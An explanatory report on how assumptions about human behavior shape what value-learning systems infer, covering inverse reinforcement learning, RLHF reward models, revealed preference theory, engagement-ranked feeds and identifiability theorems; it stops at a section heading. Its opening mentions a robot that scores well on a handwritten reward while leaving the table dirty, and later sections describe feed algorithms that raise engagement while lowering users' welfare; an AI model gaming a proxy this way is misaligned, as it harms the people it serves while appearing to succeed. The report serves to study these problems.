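# How researchers' assumptions about human behavior shape the values that AI systems learn

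## What must a value learner assume about people?

Value learning means inferring what people want from their behavior or feedback, so that a machine can act on it. Engineers turned to it because many goals are easy to recognize but hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer can try to write a formula that scores how clean the table is from the robot's sensor readings, but the robot will often find a way to score well while leaving the table dirty.

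A value learner has to infer what people want from what they do. Actions are never enough evidence by themselves, so the researcher has to supply a rule for how wants turn into actions, and that rule is always simpler than people's real behavior.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the task of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and researchers use it to represent what someone wants. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL, a model of travelers' route preferences with 360 million parameters. Google researchers estimated it from 110 million Google Maps trips. They used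 the roads travelers took, rather than survey answers, to infer how much they minded hills or traffic, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

The other main form of value learning starts from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. The average answer took three to five seconds. From these answers they trained a reward model, a network that scores behavior to predict which clip people will prefer, then trained a second network to earn high scores. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, applied the method to text. Their contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the reward model turned those rankings into one number per answer.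 The textbook chapter *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that researchers ask people which of two outputs is better, instead of asking for a mark for each, because people give marks inconsistently.

### The vocabulary of decisions

Both forms borrow their terms from the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of someone acting over time. A state is the situation at a given moment: a diner stands at a counter that has cake and salad left. An action is something the diner can do there. A policy is a rule that says which action the diner takes in each state, or with what probability. The discount factor, written γ and usually a little below 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. With γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its face value. The total that a person is supposed to care about is then

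reward now + γ × reward at the next step + γ² × reward at the step after, and so on.

The value of taking action a in state s, written Q*(s, a), is the immediate reward for that action plus the discounted reward the person can expect from then on by choosing as well as possible.

Choosing any of these quantities involves an assumption about people. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, added up the rewards within each clip without discounting. They note that this could be read as assuming the rater doesn't care when things happen in the clip, and that using a discount, or inferring the rater's own, would have been just as reasonable.

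### Running a model of behavior backwards

A behavioral model, sometimes called a planner, is the assumed rule that turns a reward function into a policy or a choice. A value learner uses this rule in reverse, to infer a reward function from behavior. For each candidate reward function, it computes how probable the observed behavior would be if people had that reward function, then keeps the candidate that makes the behavior most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. A Bayesian version also weighs how plausible each candidate was beforehand, and returns a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one.

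Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the same calculation can be used to learn from both demonstrations and comparisons. It treats each as a choice from a set of options, which are the two clips on the screen for a comparison and every course of action the person could have demonstrated for a demonstration. The calculation also applies to behavior that nobody meant as feedback. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can infer that whatever it was about to do was worse than stopping.

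A machine could avoid these assumptions by just copying people. Rawat and Rust note that imitation learning, which predicts actions from states, does not need to assume that anyone acts rationally. But a copy of behavior does not explain what the behavior was for. Economists who want to know whether a tax change would leave people better off, and engineers who want a machine to act sensibly in situations outside the demonstrations, need the reward function, and to infer it they need a behavioral model.

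### The three standard models

Most IRL algorithms rely on one of three behavioral models, which Skalse and Abate (2023) compare in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

The simplest assumption is optimality, meaning that the person always takes an action with the highest Q*. Real demonstrators don't, and the model works poorly when they don't. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) added noise to a good controller to produce five imperfect demonstrations of a simulated helicopter trying to hover. A learning method that looked for a goal under which this flying would be optimal did poorly because no such goal existed.

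Boltzmann rationality allows for lapses. The person chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a in state s) = exp(β × Q*(s, a)) / sum of exp(β × Q*(s, b)) over all available actions b.

The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the person approaches optimality. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), who brought this formula into IRL in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explicitly assumed that the expert is trying to maximize total reward and that the expert's policy doesn't change over time. They interpreted their version of β as the degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. The model assumes more competence than it appears to. As *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to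 know the exact value of every action, so the model allows for errors in choosing actions but not in knowing their value.

Under maximal causal entropy, the person follows the policy that maximizes

the expected sum of γᵗ × (reward at step t + α × entropy of the choice at step t),

where entropy measures how evenly the person spreads probability over the available actions, and α is a weight. The person behaves as if variety earned a small bonus. The resulting choice probabilities are again exponential in the value of each action, but that value now includes the bonuses still to come.

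The Boltzmann and causal-entropy models make the same predictions for a single choice with nothing after it, but they differ over several steps. Suppose a diner picks a restaurant and then a dish. One restaurant serves one dish, the other serves two, and all three dishes are equally good. With β and α both at 1 and no discounting, the Boltzmann model predicts that the diner enters each restaurant half the time. The causal-entropy model predicts that the diner chooses the larger menu two times in three, because it allows more variety. Now suppose a learner uses each model to infer values from a diner who visits both restaurants equally often and picks evenly between the two dishes on the larger menu. The Boltzmann learner infers that all three dishes are equally good. The causal-entropy learner infers that the dish on the short menu is better by about 0.69, because its quality must make up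 for the lack of choice.

Skalse and Abate say in *Understanding the Impact of Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a plain-language account for the website AIhub, that all three models essentially assume that people are noisily optimal. They add that data from real people differ observably from data generated with these models. The models are therefore idealizations, simplifying assumptions that the researcher knows, or could know, to be false. Misspecification is the resulting mismatch between the assumed behavioral model and the process that produced the data.

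Reward models rest on a special case of the Boltzmann formula. With only two options, A and B, it reduces to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B))).

With β = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model, which the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls simple and widely used. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Because only differences matter, adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. Ouyang and colleagues were therefore able to shift their scores so that the contractors' own demonstration answers averaged zero.

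### Cake and salad

Suppose a person who can have cake or salad picks cake 73% of the time. The odds are 73 to 27, about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. Turned around, the two-option formula reads

log-odds of choosing cake = β × (value of cake − value of salad).

With β = 1, cake is worth 1 more than salad. With β = 2, the researcher assumes the person chooses more reliably, so a difference of only 0.5 is enough to produce the same 73%.

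A third researcher thinks that cake is tempting, so a person at the counter acts as if cake were worth 2 points more than they actually value it. If β is still 1, the log-odds of 1 must equal the true gap plus 2. The true gap is then −1, and this researcher concludes that the person prefers salad.

| Assumed behavioral model | Predicted share of cake | Value of cake minus value of salad | Inferred preference |
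|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 73% | 1 | cake |
| Boltzmann, β = 2 | 73% | 0.5 | cake |
| Boltzmann, β = 1, plus a temptation worth 2 toward cake | 73% | −1 | salad |

The change in β is the milder of the two. It halves the gap and leaves cake ahead, and it starts to matter when a machine weighs that gap against something on a separate scale, such as a price or another person's wishes. The temptation term reverses the answer. A machine that plans this person's meals would serve cake under the first two models and salad under the third, and the record of past lunches favors none of them. (Strict optimality has little to offer here. A person who always takes the best option would choose both foods only if they were exactly tied, and the 73% would then mean nothing.)

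The assumption changes the learned values without changing the fit to the data. Researchers normally catch a bad model because it predicts badly, but here all three predict equally well. Rawat and Rust describe the same problem in economics. To identify a single reward function, economists often fix the reward of one reference action in each state. If they fix it wrongly, the estimated rewards are wrong even though the model fits the observed behavior perfectly.

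Sampling error is a different problem, and an easier one to solve. The usual 95% interval for the log-odds runs from about 0.55 to 1.44 after 100 lunches, and from about 0.95 to 1.04 after 10,000. But the third researcher's estimate tightens in the same way around −1, so more data of this kind only makes each researcher surer of the answer their assumption led to. Skalse and Abate build their mathematical framework around this case. They assume that the learner has unlimited data and settles on a reward function that exactly reproduces the observed behavior under the assumed model. That reward function can still be wrong if people choose by some other rule. Different evidence, such as what the person orders a day ahead, can sometimes help, but a theorem shows that no amount of behavioral data can separate values from errors without some further assumption.

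Even the first row of the table, where the person chooses salad at 27 of every hundred lunches, can be interpreted in two ways. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the salads are lapses by someone who values cake more. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain it, the person never slips. Each day brings passing tastes and circumstances that the person knows about and the researcher doesn't, and on 27 days in a hundred they made salad the better lunch. If those hidden influences follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, the same exponential formula gives the choice probabilities. A machine that overrode the salad choices would be correcting mistakes under the first interpretation, but ignoring what the person wanted under the second.

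### Where the researcher's choices enter

Noise and temptation are only two of the things that a researcher has to settle about people before the learning can start.

- The researcher chooses the features, meaning the properties of an outcome that the reward function may depend on, so if nobody recorded prices, a liking for cheap lunches can pass for a liking for cake.
- The researcher decides which options the person was choosing among, and Jeon and colleagues warn that this guess can be wrong when, as with demonstrations, nobody observes the full set.
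- The researcher decides what information the person had about the consequences of each action, which economists often settle by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities.
- The researcher picks the form and amount of noise: Christiano and colleagues built in a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, while Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, report that practitioners typically treat β as one fixed constant.
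- The researcher decides which choices to correct as biased and how, as Horter and colleagues do when they have a language model judge how likely each answer is to reflect a cognitive bias and then lower β for the suspect ones.
- The researcher decides whose answers to pool, and Ouyang and colleagues fitted a single set of scores to the rankings of a team of about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

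## Do choices alone reveal what a person values?

Economists faced this question decades before engineers did. They explained purchases by supposing that shoppers maximize utility, a number for how much they want each bundle of goods, but nobody could measure utility with much certainty. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed starting from purchases instead. A shopper who buys one bundle when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first. This approach, called revealed preference theory, infers values from behavior much as Ng and Russell's original IRL does, and it also assumes that people never choose by mistake.

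### From purchases to a utility function

Samuelson's central condition, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that a shopper who buys bundle A when B is affordable must never buy B when A is affordable.

Suppose a shopper spends $10 a week on cake and salad. In the first week, a slice of cake costs $2 and a salad costs $1. In the second week, the prices swap. A shopper who buys 4 slices and 2 salads in the first week, then 2 slices and 4 salads in the second, breaks the axiom. In each week, the other week's basket would have cost only $8, so the purchases reveal a preference for each basket over the other. A shopper who buys 2 slices and 6 salads in the first week, then 6 slices and 2 salads in the second, satisfies the axiom, because in each week the other basket would have cost $14.

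The weak axiom compares two bundles at a time. With three or more goods, preferences can run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) even though no two bundles contradict each other, so later economists added stronger axioms that forbid circles of any length. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that for any finite list of purchases without such circles, there is a utility function that the shopper could have been maximizing all along. To find one, the economist looks for a utility u for each week's basket, and a positive weight λ for each week, that satisfy this condition for every pair of weeks i and j:

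uᵢ − uⱼ ≤ λⱼ × (cost of basket i at week j's prices − cost of basket j at week j's prices).

The bracket is −2 in both directions for the inconsistent shopper, so each basket would have to be strictly better than the other, and no utility function fits. For the consistent shopper it is +4 in both directions, so the purchases fit utility functions that rank the first basket higher, the second higher, or the two equally.

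If a person's choices are consistent, some utility function fits them, but many others may fit too. A function's numbers only rank the options, because any rescaling that keeps the order predicts the same purchases. The Boltzmann model estimates how much more people value one option than another from how often they choose the worse one. Samuelson's shopper never chooses the worse option, so this method can't be used on the shopper's choices.

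### Duty, manners and beliefs

A utility function that fits someone's choices may have little to do with what is good for them. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, made this objection to the older economic premise that self-interest alone moves people. He distinguished sympathy from commitment. People act from sympathy if they try to stop torture because the thought of it makes them sick, and from commitment if it leaves them no worse off but they act because they think it is wrong. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, notes that sympathy is easier to reconcile with the orthodox theory. An economist can add other people's welfare to the things that make a person happy, but a committed person may knowingly choose what leaves them worse off. In a passage quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), Sen writes that choice may be "a compromise among a variety of considerations",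 with personal welfare as just one of them.

If a nurse volunteers for Christmas shifts so that colleagues with children can stay home, a scheduling program that learns from choices might infer that the nurse likes working at Christmas.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks that economists can accommodate commitment if they clearly define a preference as a total evaluation, a ranking that includes everything the person considers relevant, even duty. Someone can prefer that one party win the Senate while rightly believing that the result won't affect their own interests. On this definition the nurse does prefer the Christmas shift, but we can no longer infer from that preference whether the shift is good for the nurse.

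Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, went further and questioned the axioms themselves. He argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's aims or norms. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote his best-known example. A dinner guest politely takes nothing rather than the last apple in the basket, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. These choices violate the weak axiom and most other standard consistency conditions, even though there is nothing odd about the guest's behavior.

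A Boltzmann learner would infer the wrong values from this guest's choices. Suppose its data cover many dinners, half with one apple and half with two, and the guest always leaves a lone apple but takes one when there are two. In the Boltzmann formula, the odds of choosing a particular apple over nothing don't depend on what else is in the basket. With β = 1, the best fit makes taking an apple worth about 0.35 less than taking nothing, and it gives the guest's actual choice a probability of only 59%. The learner therefore represents good manners as a mild dislike of apples plus a lot of noise. The poor fit would at least show the researcher that something was wrong, whereas the fit in the tempting cake example did not.

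Bossert and Suzumura address this problem by having the observer list the options that a norm forbids on each menu. The person's choice then has to be at least as good as only the remaining options. Once the observer rules out taking the last apple, the guest's behavior fits a stable liking for apples. But the observer has to know the norm in advance. Bossert and Suzumura allow any list of forbidden options, though they don't recommend arbitrary ones. An observer who can invent norms freely can therefore rationalize any record of choices by forbidding whatever the person didn't choose.

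In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The extra option gives the guest information about the host, which changes what the guest expects going for tea to involve.

Hausman objects to revealed preference theory mainly because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A diner who prefers salad may take cake because they wrongly think the salad has run out. An observer who doesn't know about the mistake will conclude that the diner prefers cake. Hausman adds that people have preferences they can never reveal by choosing. In a two-player game, my best move may depend on how I rank outcomes that only you can choose between.

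Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts part of this objection. On her account, economists have to say something about what is in a person's mind, but only to describe the options the person is choosing between. The mistaken diner chose between cake and going without, so the choice reveals a preference for cake over nothing. Preference itself can still be a pattern in behavior, and economists can keep their usual methods.

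Hausman also complains that if preferences are just choices, then "David chose it because he preferred it" explains nothing. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that he assumes the wrong view of explanation. She recommends a view on which a theory can explain many different choices by bringing them under one pattern, without identifying their causes. The dispute continues, and Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, finds it surprising that the theory has survived so much criticism.

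Thoma's answer works better for an economist than for a value learner. An economist studying insurance can often find out what customers were offered and what they knew, whereas a robot watching someone in a kitchen usually has to guess what options the person has and what they know about them.

### Prices from social security numbers

The objections so far assume that people have preferences and that observers may misread them. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reported evidence that people may have no settled preference for some quantities.

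Fifty-five business students saw six products with an average retail price of about $70, but were not told any prices. For each product, they wrote down whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. A random device determined whether either answer would lead to an actual sale, under rules that made it best to answer honestly.

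The digits should have been irrelevant, but students with numbers above the median offered between 57% and 107% more than the others, depending on the product. The gap between the top and bottom fifths was even wider.

| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth of numbers | Average offer, highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
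| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

*Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, by the same researchers, explains that differences in taste can't account for this because the digits are effectively random, so the groups should have the same underlying tastes and knowledge of wine.

But more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than the trackball and the rare wine more than the average one. The researchers suggest that a person starts with a range of acceptable prices, such as $5 to $30 for the average wine. If they are asked whether they would pay $25, an arbitrary price within that range, they could answer either way. If they say yes, they will also value the better bottle at $25 or more, so their later answers are consistent with the first. A shopper who remembered every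 past choice and tried to be consistent would never break Samuelson's axioms, even if the first choice was arbitrary.

The students may not have known what such products were worth. To test this, Ariely and colleagues played an unpleasant 30-second tone to 132 people at MIT and asked how much payment they would need to hear it again. Everyone had just heard the tone, so they knew what they were pricing. People first asked about a payment of 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, while those first asked about 10 cents wanted about 40.

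These samples are small, and the researchers leave open whether the students had no personal values for the products or just couldn't retrieve them. A person may be sure which wine is better and still be poor at putting a price on it. Either way, the stable part of the students' answers was how they ranked similar products. A machine that learns from such answers could choose well between two wines, but its decisions about how much to spend on wine would partly depend on the students' social security numbers.

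The experiment also weakens a standard piece of evidence for stable values, that people buy less of something when its price rises. Ariely and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker, who observed in 1962 that shoppers who picked at random from everything they could afford would do the same.

### Predicting a choice and judging it

Economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend the focus on choices in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They argue that evidence about the brain cannot refute a standard economic model, because such a model makes predictions only about choices. They also reject the proposal to judge policies by "true utility" (what makes people happy) instead of "choice utility" (the ranking of options that fits their choices). As the economics blog Noahpinion (2015) points out, they don't deny that economists can borrow ideas from psychology and use experiments that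 challenge their assumptions about behavior.

This position is strongest when the aim is prediction. A cafeteria can forecast how many slices of cake it will sell without knowing whether its customers are giving in to temptation, because all three models of the cake eater in the previous section predict the same order. Gul and Pesendorfer's approach also keeps economists from replacing people's choices with their own opinions about how people should live. But *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics already relies on evidence other than choices, because parts of the theory have content that no general choice procedure could reveal.

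Judging what is good for someone takes more than predicting what they will choose. If being "better off" just means getting what one would choose, nobody can ever choose badly, and a machine that makes a tempting cake easier to reach has helped the person who takes it. To say that the machine may have done harm, a researcher needs some standard besides the choice itself. Economists who work on preference purification, which tries to reconstruct what people would have preferred without reasoning errors, also need such a standard.

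Choices can mislead about welfare even when nobody makes an error. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) studied cases where the act of choosing causes guilt, pride or anxiety. Someone who keeps money that they could have shared may feel worse than if they had received the same money without having to choose. The researchers found, in a laboratory experiment on redistribution and in surveys about important economic decisions, that people's preferences depended on the set of options. As a result, standard revealed preference methods mismeasured welfare. Self-reported happiness and satisfaction didn't capture everything that mattered to welfare either.

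### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media companies use people's choices both to predict what they will do and to judge what they want. The companies assume that people engage with what they want to see, so their ranking algorithms predict which posts a person will click, share, reply to or linger over, and show more of those posts.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model a platform whose users have inconsistent preferences, so what they choose in the moment can differ from what they actually want. The platform aims to make them better off but can observe only their engagement.

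As a simplified example, suppose the first 10 posts in a session are each worth 1 point to the user, after allowing for the time they take, and every later post takes away half a point. On reflection, the user would stop after 10. But after the tenth post and each one that follows, there is some chance they keep scrolling on impulse.

| Posts worth reading | Chance of scrolling on by impulse | Average posts viewed | Average value of a session |
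|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 11 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 90% | 19 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 95% | 29 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 90% | 29 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 96% | 34 | −2 |

If a platform makes its posts harder to put down, sessions grow from 11 posts to 29, while their value to the user almost disappears. If it then makes the posts harder still to put down, the average session leaves the user worse off than not using the platform. A user who notices this will quit, and engagement drops from its highest level to zero. In their fuller model, Kleinberg and colleagues derive both the long sessions that give users very little and the steady growth in engagement that ends when people go "cold turkey".

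The third and fourth rows have the same average session length, but in one the platform hooked the user, and in the other it found 10 more posts worth reading. Whether more engagement makes people better off therefore depends on how the platform changed its content, which we can't tell from average session length.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues looked for such a gap on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first 10 that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and the 10 most recent from accounts the person followed. The second set was a baseline, since some people would see angry tweets from the accounts they follow even without the algorithm. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether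 they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one.

The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers varied in the baseline set. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about the other political side (0.17). Participants liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall (0.06) but liked its political tweets less than the baseline ones (0.18). Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed.

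These differences are modest and come from one period and from online workers who were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. They are still evidence against treating engagement as approval, at least for politics. The overall result suggests that engagement is a better guide to what people want from the rest of their feed.

Milli and colleagues also tested a feed based on stated preferences. From each person's roughly 20 tweets, they picked the 10 that the person said they most wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it removed tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Stated preferences have problems too. And with only 20 tweets to choose from, the experiment can't show what a platform could do with its full supply.

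*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of behavior by the same people. The study asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition and caring, and measured how often posts in their feeds expressed each one. It then used a rank correlation to compare the order of the values in people's answers with their order in the posts. The correlation is 1 when the orders match and −1 when one reverses the other. Posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow matched their stated values fairly well, at 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted tended toward the opposite order, at −0.15. This mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

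Replies may be part of the reason. Posts that people liked or reposted tended to match their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 across the two parties. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats, which makes sense if people often reply to argue. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that when Democrats argue with posts they dislike, they cause the algorithm to show them more such posts. They haven't tested this causally, and their data on individual engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people. Still, somebody has to decide how much each action counts, and a platform that learned mainly from follows and reposts would produce a different profile of these users from one that learned mainly from replies.

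## Could more data or a preference for simplicity settle the matter?

Economists and platforms see only a small part of what people do, but even a complete record of what someone would do in every possible situation would narrow down that person's values only if the researcher already knew how the person turns values into choices. If the researcher has to work out both at once, every set of values fits the record, and the simplest explanation may not be the right one.

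### What stays open when the model is right

Suppose a person chooses exactly as the Boltzmann model describes, and the researcher has unlimited data on their choices. The person's reward function is identifiable if this data would rule out every other reward function, except those that differ from it in harmless ways.

One ambiguity is scale. As in the cake example, a researcher who doesn't know β can double every reward and halve β without changing any prediction or the ranking of the options.

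Another is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Give every state an arbitrary number Φ, called its potential, and change the reward for each step to

old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state).

A person loses on leaving a state whatever they gained by entering it, after discounting. Over a whole course of action, these changes cancel except for −Φ(starting state), which doesn't depend on what the person does.

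For example, a diner enters a cafeteria, walks left to the cake counter or right to the salad counter, and eats there. Eating cake is worth 2 to the diner, eating salad is worth 1, and γ is 0.9. We can then set Φ to 2 at the cake counter, 1 at the salad counter and 0 everywhere else.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk left to the cake counter | 0 | 1.8 |
| Walk right to the salad counter | 0 | 0.9 |
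| Eat cake | 2 | 0 |
| Eat salad | 1 | 0 |
| Total value of going left | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Total value of going right | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Under the original reward function the diner likes cake, while under the shaped one the diner likes walking left and doesn't care about food. Both functions predict the same choices with the same probabilities.

Rewards can also shift between the possible results of a single action without changing behavior. Suppose the dish of the day is soup half the time and stew the other half. A diner who values soup at 2 and stew at 4 will order the dish of the day as often as one who values soup at 0 and stew at 6, because the average is 3 either way.

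Skalse and Abate proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models leave only two ambiguities, shaping and this kind of redistribution, if the researcher knows β or the entropy weight. They also proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. So a machine that learns the wrong reward function from among those the data can't distinguish will still rank all policies correctly, as long as it acts in the same cafeteria with the same discount factor.

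The optimality model leaves more of a person's preferences undetermined. If someone always takes cake, their choices show that they like cake best, but not whether they prefer soup or salad. A machine that learns from these choices can serve them well while cake is available, but has no basis for choosing between soup and salad when it isn't.

### Watching people in several environments

These harmless differences can become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose the cafeteria swaps its counters. A machine with the original reward function will turn right to fetch the diner's cake, but one that learned to value walking left will come back with salad. Or suppose the kitchen starts serving stew 90% of the time. The dish of the day is now worth 3.8 under one set of values and 5.4 under the other, so ordering it is better than ordering a dish worth 4 only under the second set.

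Skalse and Abate proved that even a tiny change removes the guarantee. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Once the dynamics or the discount factor change, the reward functions that fit the old behavior can be as far apart as this scale allows. (For the discount factor, this requires that actions make some difference to what happens next.)

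The discount factor shows why a small change can matter. If a learner assumes that γ is 0.9 and a machine then plans with 0.89, the shaping terms no longer cancel. They leave a bonus of 0.01 × Φ for entering each state. Since Φ can be any number, the bonus can be larger than all the person's real rewards combined. This is a worst case. A learner that penalized large rewards would avoid the most extreme potentials, but the person's behavior would not rule them out.

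A researcher can often fix this by watching the person in the new environment too. If the counters swap places and the diner then turns right, they didn't come for the walk. Rawat and Rust describe several theorems of this kind. Cao and colleagues (2021) proved that observing behavior in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics identifies the rewards up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues (2022) gave a condition under which a learned reward function works in new environments even if the researcher can't identify it fully. Yao and colleagues (2024) showed that watching experts who plan over different horizons can identify the discount factor as well as the rewards.

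Kim and colleagues (2021) asked when a single environment could be enough. One of their conditions excludes environments that force a person through a fixed cycle. If a commuter is always at home one step and away the next, a learner can shift reward from every home state to every away state, and the total reward of every possible path will change by the same amount.

All of these results assume that the researcher has the right behavioral model. They also assume that the researcher can observe people in suitably different environments, which Rawat and Rust call a luxury.

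### What economists fix in advance

Economists face the same ambiguity in dynamic discrete choice, where they infer preferences from a series of choices, such as when to replace a car. In a model with ten states and three actions, the reward function has 30 numbers, but behavior provides only 20, two independent probabilities for each state. The ten missing numbers, one for each state, correspond to the freedom to choose Φ.

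Rawat and Rust explain how economists fill the gap. Economists first assume a distribution for the passing tastes that the researcher can't see, which lets them turn choice probabilities into differences in value. They then fix the reward of one reference action in each state, which turns those differences into values. Finally, they subtract the part of each value that comes from the future, which requires a discount factor and the person's beliefs about what will happen next.

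In the original cafeteria, the diner's choices show only that going left is worth 0.9 more than going right. If walking has no reward, cake is worth 1 more than salad when the discount factor γ is 0.9, but 1.8 more when γ is 0.5. Economists often assume a value for γ, but Abbring and Daljord (2020) showed that economists can sometimes infer it by restricting the rewards instead.

An economist who skipped these steps could set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This would fit the behavior perfectly, but it would count an action's future benefits as part of its immediate reward. A student who sits through dull lectures to get a degree would appear to enjoy the lectures.

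Sometimes there is a believable reference action. Lee and colleagues (2026) studied serialized fiction, which readers can always stop reading, and set the reward for stopping to zero. But the value of stopping can depend on the state. If a reader has something better to do on Saturdays, a model that sets the reward for stopping to zero every day will give too low an estimate of how much they like the story on Saturdays.

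Economists can also assume the goal and infer the beliefs. Anderson and colleagues (2025) assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game they are serving in, and used the players' serves to infer what the players believed about their chances of winning with each type of serve.

Some predictions don't require a unique reward function. If the cafeteria hands out a voucher worth 0.5 at the salad counter, the voucher raises the value of going right from 0.9 to 1.4 under both the original and shaped reward functions, so they predict the same response. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) on which predictions can be made safely without a unique reward function. A researcher who needs only one of these predictions doesn't have to resolve the rest of the ambiguity.

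### Any values fit any behavior

So far, this report has assumed that the researcher knows the behavioral model. In an introduction to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah writes that a machine can't learn people's biases and values at the same time "without more assumptions."

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give the full argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair, a planner and a reward function. The planner, or behavioral model, contains all of the person's reasoning ability and biases. A pair is compatible with a policy if the planner produces that policy when given the reward function. The learner knows the person's policy perfectly and has to find the right pair.

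Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. They prove it by choosing any reward function and any policy, then defining a planner that produces that policy whatever reward function it receives. The planner produces the policy when given the chosen reward function, so the two are compatible. They call the proof trivial. The second half of the theorem is that any planner that can produce the policy can do so with some reward function, so behavior does little to narrow down the planner either.

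The temptation term in the cake example was a mild case of this. A researcher could make the lunches fit any value for cake by adding enough temptation.

Amin and Singh (2016) divided the ambiguity in IRL into two kinds. The first, the scale of the rewards, is harmless, and a learner can resolve the second by observing optimal behavior under every possible set of dynamics. Armstrong and Mindermann add a third kind, between values and errors, which observing a person in more environments may not resolve. They assume the learner already has a complete description of what the person would do in every situation, so more observations would add no information. They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some further premise.

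A machine can't avoid the problem by being cautious, because no policy is safe under every reward function. A policy's regret is how much less reward it gets than the best possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which shows that every policy has, under some reward function, at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

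This is because no policy can do well under both a reward function and its negative. Take the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, and suppose the best earns 10 and the worst earns 0. A machine whose policy earns 7 has a regret of 3. If the person's real values are the opposite, the best policy earns 0 and the machine earns −7, so its regret is 7. The two regrets always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. Both reward functions fit the person's behavior, so the machine can't rule either out.

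### Why simplicity doesn't obviously help

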